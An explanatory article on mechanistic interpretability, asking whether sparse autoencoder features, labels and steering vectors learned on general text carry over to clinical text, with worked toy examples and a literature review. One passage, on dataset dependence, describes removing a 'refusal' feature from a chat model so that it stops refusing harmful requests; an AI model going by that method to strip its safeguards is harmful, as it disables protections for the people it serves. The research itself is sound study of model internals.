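# Do interpretable features learned on general text transfer to medicine and other specialist domains?

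## What features, dictionaries and steering vectors are, and what it means for them to transfer

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through several dozen layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. One of their main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites one of those lists as a sum of a few parts, called features. Many features match something a person can name, such as a city or a disease. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers. Researchers also add such directions to a model's internal numbers to change its behavior, which is called steering.

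Most of this work starts from general text, largely web pages, but medicine is one of the fields where people most want to use it. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe how a hospital might do so. In their example, a model concludes that a patient has acute heart failure, and a reviewer sees that features for fluid in the lung tissue, an enlarged heart on the chest x-ray and weak pumping on ultrasound were active. They present this as a way to audit a model after the fact, but say it cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. Even that modest use relies on three assumptions that can fail separately: that features for clinical concepts exist, that they activate when they should on a patient's chart, and that their labels are accurate there.

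### Activations, and why a neuron is the wrong unit

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token and each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called the activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this vector builds up. It starts as an embedding, the token's initial vector. Each layer reads the current vector through a linear map and adds the result of its computation back. The running sum is called the residual stream, and all layers pass information to each other through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

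A single coordinate of the residual stream has no special link to a concept, because one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. This argument doesn't apply to the neurons inside a layer, but a single neuron can still respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction (a particular mix of neurons), and the overlaps do little harm because only a few concepts are present at once. This remains a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can mix concepts even without it. Either way, the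 practical advice is to look for directions instead of neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and computes a strength for each of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The decoder adds the features back up:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

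Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this token (zero for nearly all features), and $\sigma$ is the function that sets the zeros. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on using many features, which for directions of length one is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

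Without the penalty, a network with more features than dimensions could copy its input perfectly through meaningless mixtures. Newer dictionaries mostly enforce sparsity through $\sigma$. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets strengths below it to zero, and leaves the others unchanged.

The loss does not measure whether features match human concepts. Studies of trained models have found that they often do, but this could be true on one kind of text and not on another.

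Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Open dictionaries are smaller. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 1 million features for Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained these on text from the same distribution as the models' pretraining data, then adapted copies to chat data for the chat versions of the models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the open releases and lists similarly broad corpora, such as SlimPajama for the Llama Scope dictionaries and FineWeb-Edu for its own. These are all general dictionaries. A specialist dictionary uses the same equations but different training data. O'Neill, Jayasekara and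 Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained theirs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers.

### A worked example

Take an imaginary model whose residual stream has three dimensions, and the sentence "She takes warfarin and started ibuprofen on Monday." Warfarin is a blood thinner and ibuprofen a common painkiller, and together they raise the risk of serious bleeding. Say the activation at the end of the sentence is $x = (3, 3, 6)$. The dictionary holds eight features, and its rule allows two to be active at a time. On this sentence those two are

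$$d_{\text{thinner}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, 1), \qquad d_{\text{painkiller}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(-2, 1, 2)$$

To keep the arithmetic short, let the biases be zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. The strength of each feature is then its dot product with $x$, which gives 6 for the blood thinner and 3 for the painkiller. Adding them up:

$$\underbrace{(3,3,6)}_{x} = \underbrace{(4,4,2)}_{6\,d_{\text{thinner}}} + \underbrace{(-2,1,2)}_{3\,d_{\text{painkiller}}} + \underbrace{(1,-2,2)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

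The first coordinate of $x$ is 3, the sum of 4 from one drug, $-2$ from the other and 1 from something else. Single coordinates are hard to interpret because they can mix contributions in this way. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $(2,5,4)$, which accounts for 45 of the 54 units of squared length in $x$, or 83%.

Now change the sentence to "Her father takes warfarin and she started ibuprofen on Monday." The drugs are the same, but they are in two different bodies and there is no interaction. Suppose the activation here is exactly $(2,5,4)$. The dictionary reconstructs it perfectly, with the same strengths of 6 and 3. So the remainder in the dangerous sentence was the interaction itself, and the dictionary's description of the two sentences is identical. (The numbers are invented and chosen to come out whole. Real remainders are messier.)

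### Scoring a dictionary, and looking for one concept

Three numbers describe how well a dictionary fits a body of text. L0 is the average number of active features per token, which is 2 in the example. Variance explained is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

taken over many tokens. Loss recovered measures what happens when researchers put the reconstruction in place of the real activation and let the model carry on. O'Neill and colleagues define it as

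$$1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{real}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{real}}}$$

where $CE$ is the model's error at predicting the next token with the reconstruction, the real activation, or all zeros in that place. If the error is 2.0 with real activations, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss.

Both fidelity scores are averages, so a concept that matters at one token in ten thousand can be missing from the reconstruction with little effect on either score. Variance explained has a worse problem, documented in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026). In many models, a few enormous activation values, often nearly the same for every input, put most of the variance along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well almost regardless of how it reconstructs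 the rest. The paper's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported unexplained share. Because the distortion varies this much between models, a score such as "98% of variance explained on clinical notes" is hard to interpret without knowing the model.

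Researchers need labelled examples to look for one particular concept. The standard baseline is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the raw activation, using weights fitted to the labels and no dictionary. Researchers can then compare the probe with a single feature used as a detector. They usually compare them by AUC, the chance that a detector scores an example with the concept above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

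### Where labels come from

A newly trained dictionary is a numbered list of unnamed directions, far too many for people to name by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to write an explanation of what a neuron responds to and then score that explanation. OpenAI released the results for every neuron in the older model GPT-2.

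Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of automated interpretation for SAE features. They run the model over 10 million tokens of web-type text and record where each feature fires. An explainer model then gets 40 short snippets, with the firing tokens and their strengths marked, and writes a brief description of the feature. In detection, a scorer model gets only that description and a fresh mix of snippets, and tries to pick out those on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marks within a snippet are on the right tokens. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, a model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the predictions are correlated with the real strengths. A further score, purity, measures whether high activations occur only on the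 named concept.

A feature's label depends on which snippets the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations describes those cases precisely but misses the rest of what the feature does. Sampling from the whole range can produce labels too broad to be informative. Some features have no simple description in terms of their inputs. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 can be described simply only by its effect on the output, which is to push the model towards words about reputation.

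Such labels can be unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests two meanings of "this neuron represents X": that the neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to X, and that it plays a causal role in how the model processes X. GPT-4's explanations of neurons did badly on both, and even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features on different corpora and found poor agreement on all four tests, even between the Pile and C4, which are both general text collections. If a label scores lower on clinical notes than on web text, the drop therefore means little until someone has measured how much the score varies between two ordinary web corpora.

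### Making a steering vector

The simplest recipe for a steering vector is the difference of means. Collect texts with the concept and texts without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|S_+|}\sum_{x \in S_+} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_-|}\sum_{x \in S_-} x$$

Adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream while the model runs should push the model towards the concept, or away from it if $\alpha$ is negative. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) use hospital discharge summaries as the texts and 17 broad disease categories from billing codes as the concepts. They average each summary's activations over its tokens, compute $v$ for each category, and add $\alpha v$ at the last token. They try strengths from 1 to 100 in both directions at every layer, pick the best setting on one half of the patients, and report the effect on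 the other half.

They also build the vector through a dictionary. They average the feature strengths in each group, subtract, and use the decoder to turn the difference back into an activation. If the two drug sentences are the two groups, the raw difference is $(3,3,6) - (2,5,4) = (1,-2,2)$, which is exactly the interaction. The feature strengths are 6 and 3 in both sentences, so the dictionary version is the zero vector. The dictionary version can therefore miss concepts the dictionary lacks, but it is not always worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found it the stronger of the two on their disease categories, which are very broad.

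### Five things "the features transfer" can mean

Coverage is the claim that the dictionary has a usable feature for the concept. The toy dictionary covers blood thinners and painkillers but not their interaction. Coverage only makes sense relative to a list of concepts, and even then it can be unclear, because a concept may be split across several narrower features (feature splitting), or its feature may fail to respond to some cases that a narrower feature responds to instead (feature absorption).

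Reconstruction is the claim that the dictionary rebuilds activations from specialist text accurately. It is the easiest claim to measure because it needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary captures any particular concept. The toy dictionary scores 83% on the dangerous sentence and 100% on the harmless one, yet misses the only difference between them that a pharmacist would care about. Conversely, a dictionary might have an excellent feature for blood thinners and still rebuild a discharge summary badly, because the summary is full of lab tables and abbreviations that web pages rarely contain.

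Detection is the claim that a feature's strength separates cases from non-cases on specialist text. A feature can pass this test without coverage, depending on which non-cases are used. Suppose the blood-thinner feature reaches 6 and 5 on two notes that record the drug interaction, and 0 on two dermatology notes that mention neither drug. Both cases score higher than both non-cases, so the AUC is 1, although the feature does not represent the interaction. If the dermatology notes are replaced with two from patients on warfarin alone, where the feature reaches 7 and 4, only two of the four pairs are ordered correctly and the AUC falls to 0.5. A high AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the negatives were.

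Whether a feature fires also depends on the kind of text. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best-scoring features for each disease category, all of which fire on full notes, and tested them on bare diagnosis names such as "acute myocardial infarction". In the Qwen models, only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten fired. The researchers take this to mean that the features respond to the clinical story and not to the term. That is plausible, but the result also means that a detector that works on notes can be nearly useless on a problem list.

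Label stability means that a feature's description, written on general text, is still true on specialist text. Suppose the painkiller feature was named from web pages on which people take ibuprofen "as needed". In ward notes, that phrase also appears with laxatives, sleeping pills and anti-nausea drugs, and the feature might fire on all of them. Its direction would be unchanged and it might still fire on every painkiller, but a reviewer who trusted the label would misread the chart. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) tests label stability directly, using labels written on one medical corpus and checked on five others.

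The claim about steering is that pushing the activation along a direction changes what the model does on specialist tasks in the intended way. Suppose the toy model's later layers produce a bleeding warning according to how far the activation points along $(1,-2,2)$. Adding any amount of the blood-thinner feature to the dangerous sentence's activation doesn't change the warning, because the two directions are perpendicular. This is true even though the feature detected the interaction well against dermatology notes. Subtracting the difference-of-means vector turns $(3,3,6)$ into $(2,5,4)$ and removes the warning without using any dictionary feature, so successful steering with a difference-of-means vector is not evidence that the dictionary transferred.

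### Whether the model knows the concept is another question

All five claims concern the tools, but the model may also not know the concept. If it had never learned that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, both sentences would give $(2,5,4)$, and no dictionary could distinguish them, however much medical text it was trained on.

The opposite case is well documented. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They add that a missing feature doesn't even mean the reconstruction lacks the information, since a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. In the drug example, combining the two features can't distinguish the sentences, because each feature has the same strength in both.

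Finding out whether the model lacks the information or the dictionary fails to capture it takes evidence from outside the dictionary. One can ask the model about the interaction or fit a probe. In the example, a probe with weights $(1,-2,2)$ gives 9 for the dangerous sentence and 0 for the harmless one, so the information is present at that layer. However, the model may not use information that a probe can find, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat their probes as a baseline and also run steering experiments. Fine-tuning a model on medical text adds another difficulty because it can change both the information in the model and the directions that represent it. To compare the model before and after fine-tuning, researchers use crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once.

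## Why a general dictionary can lack a feature for a rare medical concept

When a model has learned a fact but its dictionary has no feature for it, the usual explanation is that the fact appears too rarely in the dictionary's training text. This explanation follows fairly directly from the dictionary's training loss.

### What a place in the dictionary is worth

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $s$ to the activation whenever it is present, in a direction that no existing feature covers. Without a feature for the concept, the reconstruction misses this part and the squared error is $s^2$. With a feature of strength $f$, the error falls to $(s-f)^2$, but the sparsity penalty adds $\lambda f$. The total is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, and the saving compared with having no feature is then

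$$s^2 - \left[(s-f)^2 + \lambda f\right] = \left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

A concept with $s$ below $\lambda/2$ is never worth a feature, however common it is. For the rest, training averages the loss over all tokens, so a feature for a concept present on a fraction $p$ of them is worth

$$V = p\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

A dictionary with $M$ places reaches its lowest loss, if the concepts don't overlap, when the places go to the $M$ concepts with the highest $V$. Clinical importance doesn't enter into it. (TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries count the cost of sparsity differently, but frequency multiplies the saving there too.)

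This example uses invented numbers, with $\lambda = 2$ and two concepts. The first is a common grammatical pattern with $s = 2$, which appears on one token in a thousand. The second is the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen from the worked example. Features for the two drugs already covered most of that activation and left a remainder of length 3, so $s = 3$. The interaction appears on one token in ten million of web text and is 100 times as frequent in medical text.

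| | Saving per occurrence | Occurrences per billion tokens, web | Value, web | Occurrences per billion tokens, medical | Value, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical pattern | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Drug interaction | 4 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Suppose the dictionary has room for a million features, and the least valuable concept that gets one is worth 4,000 on this scale. The interaction gets no feature on web text, where its value is a tenth of that cut-off, but it gets one on medical text, where its value is ten times the cut-off. The grammatical pattern gets a feature on both.

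The cut-off would also move, because other medical concepts would become more frequent too, while celebrities, football clubs and programming languages would mostly drop out. The drug interaction would be more likely to get a feature because those topics would leave places free in the dictionary, but it would gain no advantage over another drug interaction that had also become 100 times as frequent.

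A larger dictionary could also help. If the value of the $n$th concept falls as $1/n$, roughly as word frequencies do, lowering the cut-off from 4,000 to 400 means expanding the dictionary from one million places to ten million. That estimate may be optimistic, because common concepts can take more than one place. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models this for concepts that occupy several dimensions, such as a circle of related directions. An SAE can lower its loss slightly by covering the circle with more, narrower features, and it may do this instead of representing rarer concepts. In the invented example, if a second feature for the grammatical pattern saved a further 0.01 per occurrence, it would be worth 10,000, which is 25 times the value of the interaction on web text.

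### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

To test coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt naming a concept and took the five strongest features at the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged from these whether any feature was specific to the concept. A feature explained as being about mid-century physicists did not count as a feature for Richard Feynman, but one whose explanation added "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did. The 60% figure for London boroughs comes from this test. The model could name tens of streets in many of the boroughs.

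The boroughs alone don't show that frequency is the reason, so the researchers counted how often 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) occurred in text resembling the dictionary's training data. Common names almost always had features and rare ones did not, with a similar threshold in all four categories. A name had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features, which are those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive features, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. From this the researchers estimate that a concept seen once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features.

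By that rule, a dictionary would need about ten million alive features on web text, or about 100,000 on medical text, to have a feature for the invented interaction. These estimates extrapolate from single words, though, and an interaction has no single name to count. The count of alive features is also imprecise for rare concepts, because a working feature for a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

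Competition for places does not easily explain why some boroughs had no feature, because about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, which left more than 20 million places unused. Rare concepts may instead come up too few times in training for a feature to form. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs some fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. If the interaction appears once in every ten million tokens, a training run of 400 million tokens contains it 40 times. More places would not fix a shortage of examples, but more medical text would help under either explanation.

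A dictionary may lack a feature for a medical concept because the concept is rare in the dictionary's training text or because it is rare in the model's own training data. The study could not separate these causes because the dictionary's training text closely resembled Claude's. If the concept appeared too rarely in the model's training data for the model to learn a clean direction for it, a new dictionary trained on hospital notes won't find one.

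### The same model with two training sets

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries on the middle layer of the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The team looked for the concept of refusal, and computed its direction as the difference between mean activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones.

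It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to rebuild the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. That chat feature fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The closest Pile feature often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers interpreted it as a coarser feature for mentions of harm. They removed each feature's direction from the model's activations and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat feature suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself, and removing the Pile feature was less effective than either.

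This was hard to see from the standard scores. On chat text, the Pile dictionary recovered 95.1% of the loss and the chat dictionary 96.2%. Similarly, a general dictionary might reconstruct ward notes tolerably well and have a feature for talk about bleeding, but lack one for patients whose prescriptions put them at risk of bleeding.

Kissane and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. At least for this concept and this small model, then, the dictionary's own training text had a large effect, which is encouraging for medical dictionaries. (O'Neill and colleagues' medical dictionaries do reconstruct medical text better, though that is a weaker test.)

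The evidence that frequency was responsible is weaker. The researchers' intuition is that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than harmful text in general, but they didn't count either. Chat logs also differ from the Pile in many other ways. The researchers didn't try a wider Pile dictionary either, and a wide enough one should find the feature if frequency was the cause.

A dictionary may also lack a feature by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a similar mismatch between Claude's dictionaries. Of 22 safety-related features listed for the one-million-feature dictionary, only 7 reappear in the list for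 the 34-million-feature one. This is weak evidence because Anthropic's lists may not be exhaustive, as the post's author accepts in the comments. Still, if a single general dictionary lacks a feature for, say, serotonin syndrome, it is worth training a second one before concluding that the concept's rarity is the cause. Chance is an unlikely explanation in the refusal case, because all three dictionaries trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the Pile. One of the three was trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens.

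Few later studies test how coverage varies with concept frequency. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from photographs of birds. The feature matched to "purple underparts" retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with that trait. The paper attributes this to how few such birds the dataset contains, but this is a single failure, explained after the fact. Nobody seems to have published a frequency curve like Anthropic's for Gemma Scope 2, which would suit such a test. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes the release as covering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and a researcher could vary model size and dictionary size separately. If Anthropic's rule carries over, even the largest of these dictionaries, with about a million features, would lack features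 for most concepts rarer than one token in a million.

### Dark matter

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), roughly estimates how many features a dictionary might miss. The largest Claude dictionary has features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but the model also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found. Olah calls these rare features the dark matter of neural networks, and suggests that they could be the vast majority of features and that finding them may never be practical. The estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop, which is far from obvious.

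In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" to mean everything a dictionary fails to reconstruct, and look for structure in it. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on passages from the Pile and collected about 247,000 activations and the error existing dictionaries made on each. They then fitted a linear map from the activation to the error and tested it on held-out activations. The map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was more predictable, at 70% to 95%.

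The drug example shows why predictable error points to missing features. The dictionary there had no feature along the unit vector $u = \tfrac{1}{3}(1,-2,2)$, so its error on any activation $x$ was the part of $x$ that lies along $u$:

$$x - \hat{x} = (u \cdot x)\,u$$

For the dangerous sentence, $u \cdot x = 3$ and the error is $(1,-2,2)$, while for the harmless one, $u \cdot x = 0$ and there is no error. The error is a linear function of $x$, so a linear map would predict it perfectly. This would also be roughly true if the dictionary lacked a thousand features whose directions were separate from those of the features it has.

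Two further results fit this reading. In middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries get wider, while the rest stays about the same size. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of the error, and the one trained on the predictable part did slightly better. It left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable.

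Predictable error can also come from sources other than missing features. The activation may have a dense component, present on nearly every token and spread over too many dimensions for a few dozen active features to represent. If that component has its own dimensions, a linear map recovers it as easily as it recovers missing features. Some dictionaries also make their reconstructions systematically too short, by about 10% in the Gemma dictionaries, and a linear map can predict that error too. Engels and colleagues checked whether this shortening explains the effect and found that it accounts for only part of it. They attribute most of the unpredictable error to mistakes the SAE introduces, but their method for separating the sources worked on simulated activations built from real dictionary features and failed on ones built from random vectors.

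Larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so much so that the errors of one can be used to predict the errors of the other. This finding comes from passages in the Pile, so it is only suggestive for clinical text, but if a small general dictionary does badly on a page of a hospital's lab results, a large one probably will too.

### Is a drug interaction one feature?

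It isn't clear that a drug interaction should have its own feature, although everything so far assumes that a concept should. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs. Most of these pairs don't interact, and those that do appear in text far less often than the individual drugs. A dictionary with a feature for every interacting pair would use many of its features for a very small reduction in loss.

A dictionary can find only what the activation contains. The activation may represent just the two drugs, warfarin and ibuprofen, while later layers work out the danger, perhaps only when a question calls for it. In that case, no dictionary trained at that layer could have a feature for the interaction, and its absence would not be a fault. Alternatively, the model may have a separate direction for warfarin with ibuprofen, which would be too rare to get its own feature in almost any general dictionary.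 Or the model may represent the consequence, using one direction for bleeding risk from this pair, dozens of other drug pairs, surgery and stomach ulcers. Bleeding is a common topic on web pages, so a general dictionary could well have a feature for that direction.

An example from Templeton and colleagues makes the last of these plausible. They gave Claude the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Sacramento completes. The five features with the largest effect on the answer were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Claude apparently didn't need a feature combining the player with the state capital. For the intermediate step, it used an ordinary California feature that is also active for earthquakes and Silicon Valley. That feature was easy to overlook because it ranked only 97th by strength across the prompt.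 The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but if drug interactions work the same way, the feature to look for when a model reads a chart is a weakly active one for bleeding, alongside those for the two drugs.

Activity in a bleeding feature would still be hard to interpret. Warfarin alone is associated with bleeding, so the feature might fire whether or not the model had taken the ibuprofen into account. Checking that both drug features are active doesn't help much, since the harmless sentence activates them just as strongly. Those two features show only that the model has read both names, and the person interpreting them would have to supply the knowledge that the combination is dangerous.

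*PolySAE* (2026) proposes changing the dictionary itself. A standard decoder adds features up, and the paper argues that it therefore can't represent both individual features and their non-linear combinations. That is too strong if taken literally, since a standard dictionary with a spare place can give a combination its own feature. The proposal is to add terms to the decoder that multiply features together. In a simplified form with pairs only,

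$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i + \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\, d_{ij}$$

In the drug example, the feature strengths are 6 and 3, so their product is 18, and a pair direction of $\tfrac{1}{18}(1,-2,2)$ adds the missing $(1,-2,2)$ to the dangerous sentence. It adds the same vector to the harmless sentence, where the strengths are also 6 and 3. Multiplying features detects that two drugs occur together, but distinguishing one patient from two requires other information.

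No study seems to have looked directly for drug-interaction features, in either a general or a medical dictionary. In the closest work, *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) studied single drugs. They gave Gemma 2 9B drug names, converted the activations to features with a general dictionary of 131,072 features, and trained a classifier on those features to predict whether each drug causes a given harm. They used 399 drug-harm pairs from a published reference set. The AUC was 0.963 for gastrointestinal bleeding and between 0.902 and 0.957 for kidney injury, liver injury and heart attack. Small neural networks trained on the raw activations did not do significantly better.

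A general dictionary can therefore preserve a lot of information about drugs, but extracting it took a classifier trained on many features. In a brief manual check, only 46.6% of the features the classifier used were even loosely connected to science. One feature used for kidney injury had a label about footwear and ankles. Berkowitz and colleagues speculate that this feature reflects conditions affecting mobility or circulation. With roughly a hundred drugs per harm and over a hundred thousand features to choose from, coincidence seems at least as likely.

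If a general dictionary has no compact set of features for "is the opposite of", it may not have one for "is dangerous with" either. The evidence on relations comes from ordinary vocabulary. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained a probe to tell whether two words, such as "happy" and "sad", were synonyms, opposites, or a general and a more specific term. In Llama 3.1 8B, they needed 256 of the dictionary's 32,768 features to get at least 90% of the effect of a reference set of 327. Adding those features to sentences about unrelated words raised the share that the probe assigned to the intended relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. However, these results measure changes in the probe's output, not in what the model writes, and a probe can spread its weights over more features than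 it needs.

Drug names raise a further difficulty, because models split them into several tokens and a dictionary processes one token at a time. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied names of drug groups, such as "adrenergic alpha-agonists", in Llama 3.1 8B and a biomedical model of the same size. They copied activations from one question into another, a method called patching, and checked whether the answer changed. Within the name, the largest effects came from the middle tokens, in the first ten layers. Probes did far better on activations summed over the whole name than on single tokens. However, the summed probes worked equally well before the first layer, when the model has only looked up each token, so they may have learned only which word pieces occur in each name. The patching result is more informative, and it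 suggests that someone checking only the last token of a drug's name could miss a feature that was active on an earlier one.

A direct test would not take much work. It needs sentences in which one patient takes both drugs, sentences in which two people take one drug each, and sentences with pairs of drugs that don't interact. The wording should vary enough that a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "father". If a probe can separate the dangerous sentences at some layer but no dictionary feature can, the dictionary is missing information that the model represents. If the probe fails until the last few layers, the model computes the interaction late, and a dictionary for the middle layers is the wrong place to look for it.

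## How one diagnosis is split, absorbed or merged across features

A dictionary that covers a diagnosis may still have no single feature that fires on every patient with that diagnosis and on nobody else. Diabetes, for example, has several main types, which are type 1, type 2 and gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy. Common drugs include insulin and metformin, and complications include retinopathy (damage to the back of the eye) and ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Someone searching a dictionary would probably find a feature labelled "diabetes" and want to use it to detect the disease.

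A diabetes feature can go wrong in three ways. In feature splitting, the dictionary has one feature for type 1 and another for type 2, but none for diabetes as a whole. In feature absorption, the diabetes feature fires except on patients with ketoacidosis, where a ketoacidosis feature fires instead and adds the diabetes direction along with its own. In hedging, the dictionary is too narrow to have a metformin feature, so part of metformin's direction ends up in the diabetes feature.

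The table shows what happens on six invented notes to the feature that a reviewer would pick as "the diabetes feature". Recall is the share of diabetes notes on which it fires, and precision is the share of its firings that fall on diabetes notes. (Doctors sometimes prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome.)

| Note | Diabetes? | Clean | Split | Absorbed | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
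| Type 2, takes metformin | yes | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Type 2, controlled by diet | yes | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| Type 1, uses an insulin pump | yes | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| Type 1, admitted with ketoacidosis | yes | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome, takes metformin | no | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| Asthma | no | silent | silent | silent | silent |
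| **Recall** | | 4/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| **Precision** | | 4/4 | 2/2 | 3/3 | 4/5 |

Splitting lowers recall the most here, but it is the easiest to repair, because a reviewer who finds the type 1 feature can combine the two and catch all four patients. Absorption lowers recall less, but the one patient it misses is the sickest. Absorption is also much harder to notice, because the feature's strongest examples all look right and its label is accurate for most patients.

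### Why the sparsity penalty causes absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept implies another. Let $g$ be the model's direction for diabetes and $h$ its direction for diabetic ketoacidosis, both of length one and perpendicular. A patient with uncomplicated diabetes gives the activation $g$, and one with ketoacidosis gives $g + h$. The activation $h$ never occurs alone. Now consider a family of dictionaries, each with two features, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

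| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes feature | $g - \delta h$ | $g$ |
| Ketoacidosis feature | $h$ | $h + \delta g$ |

On $g$, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. On $g + h$, they are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (h + \delta g) = g + h$$

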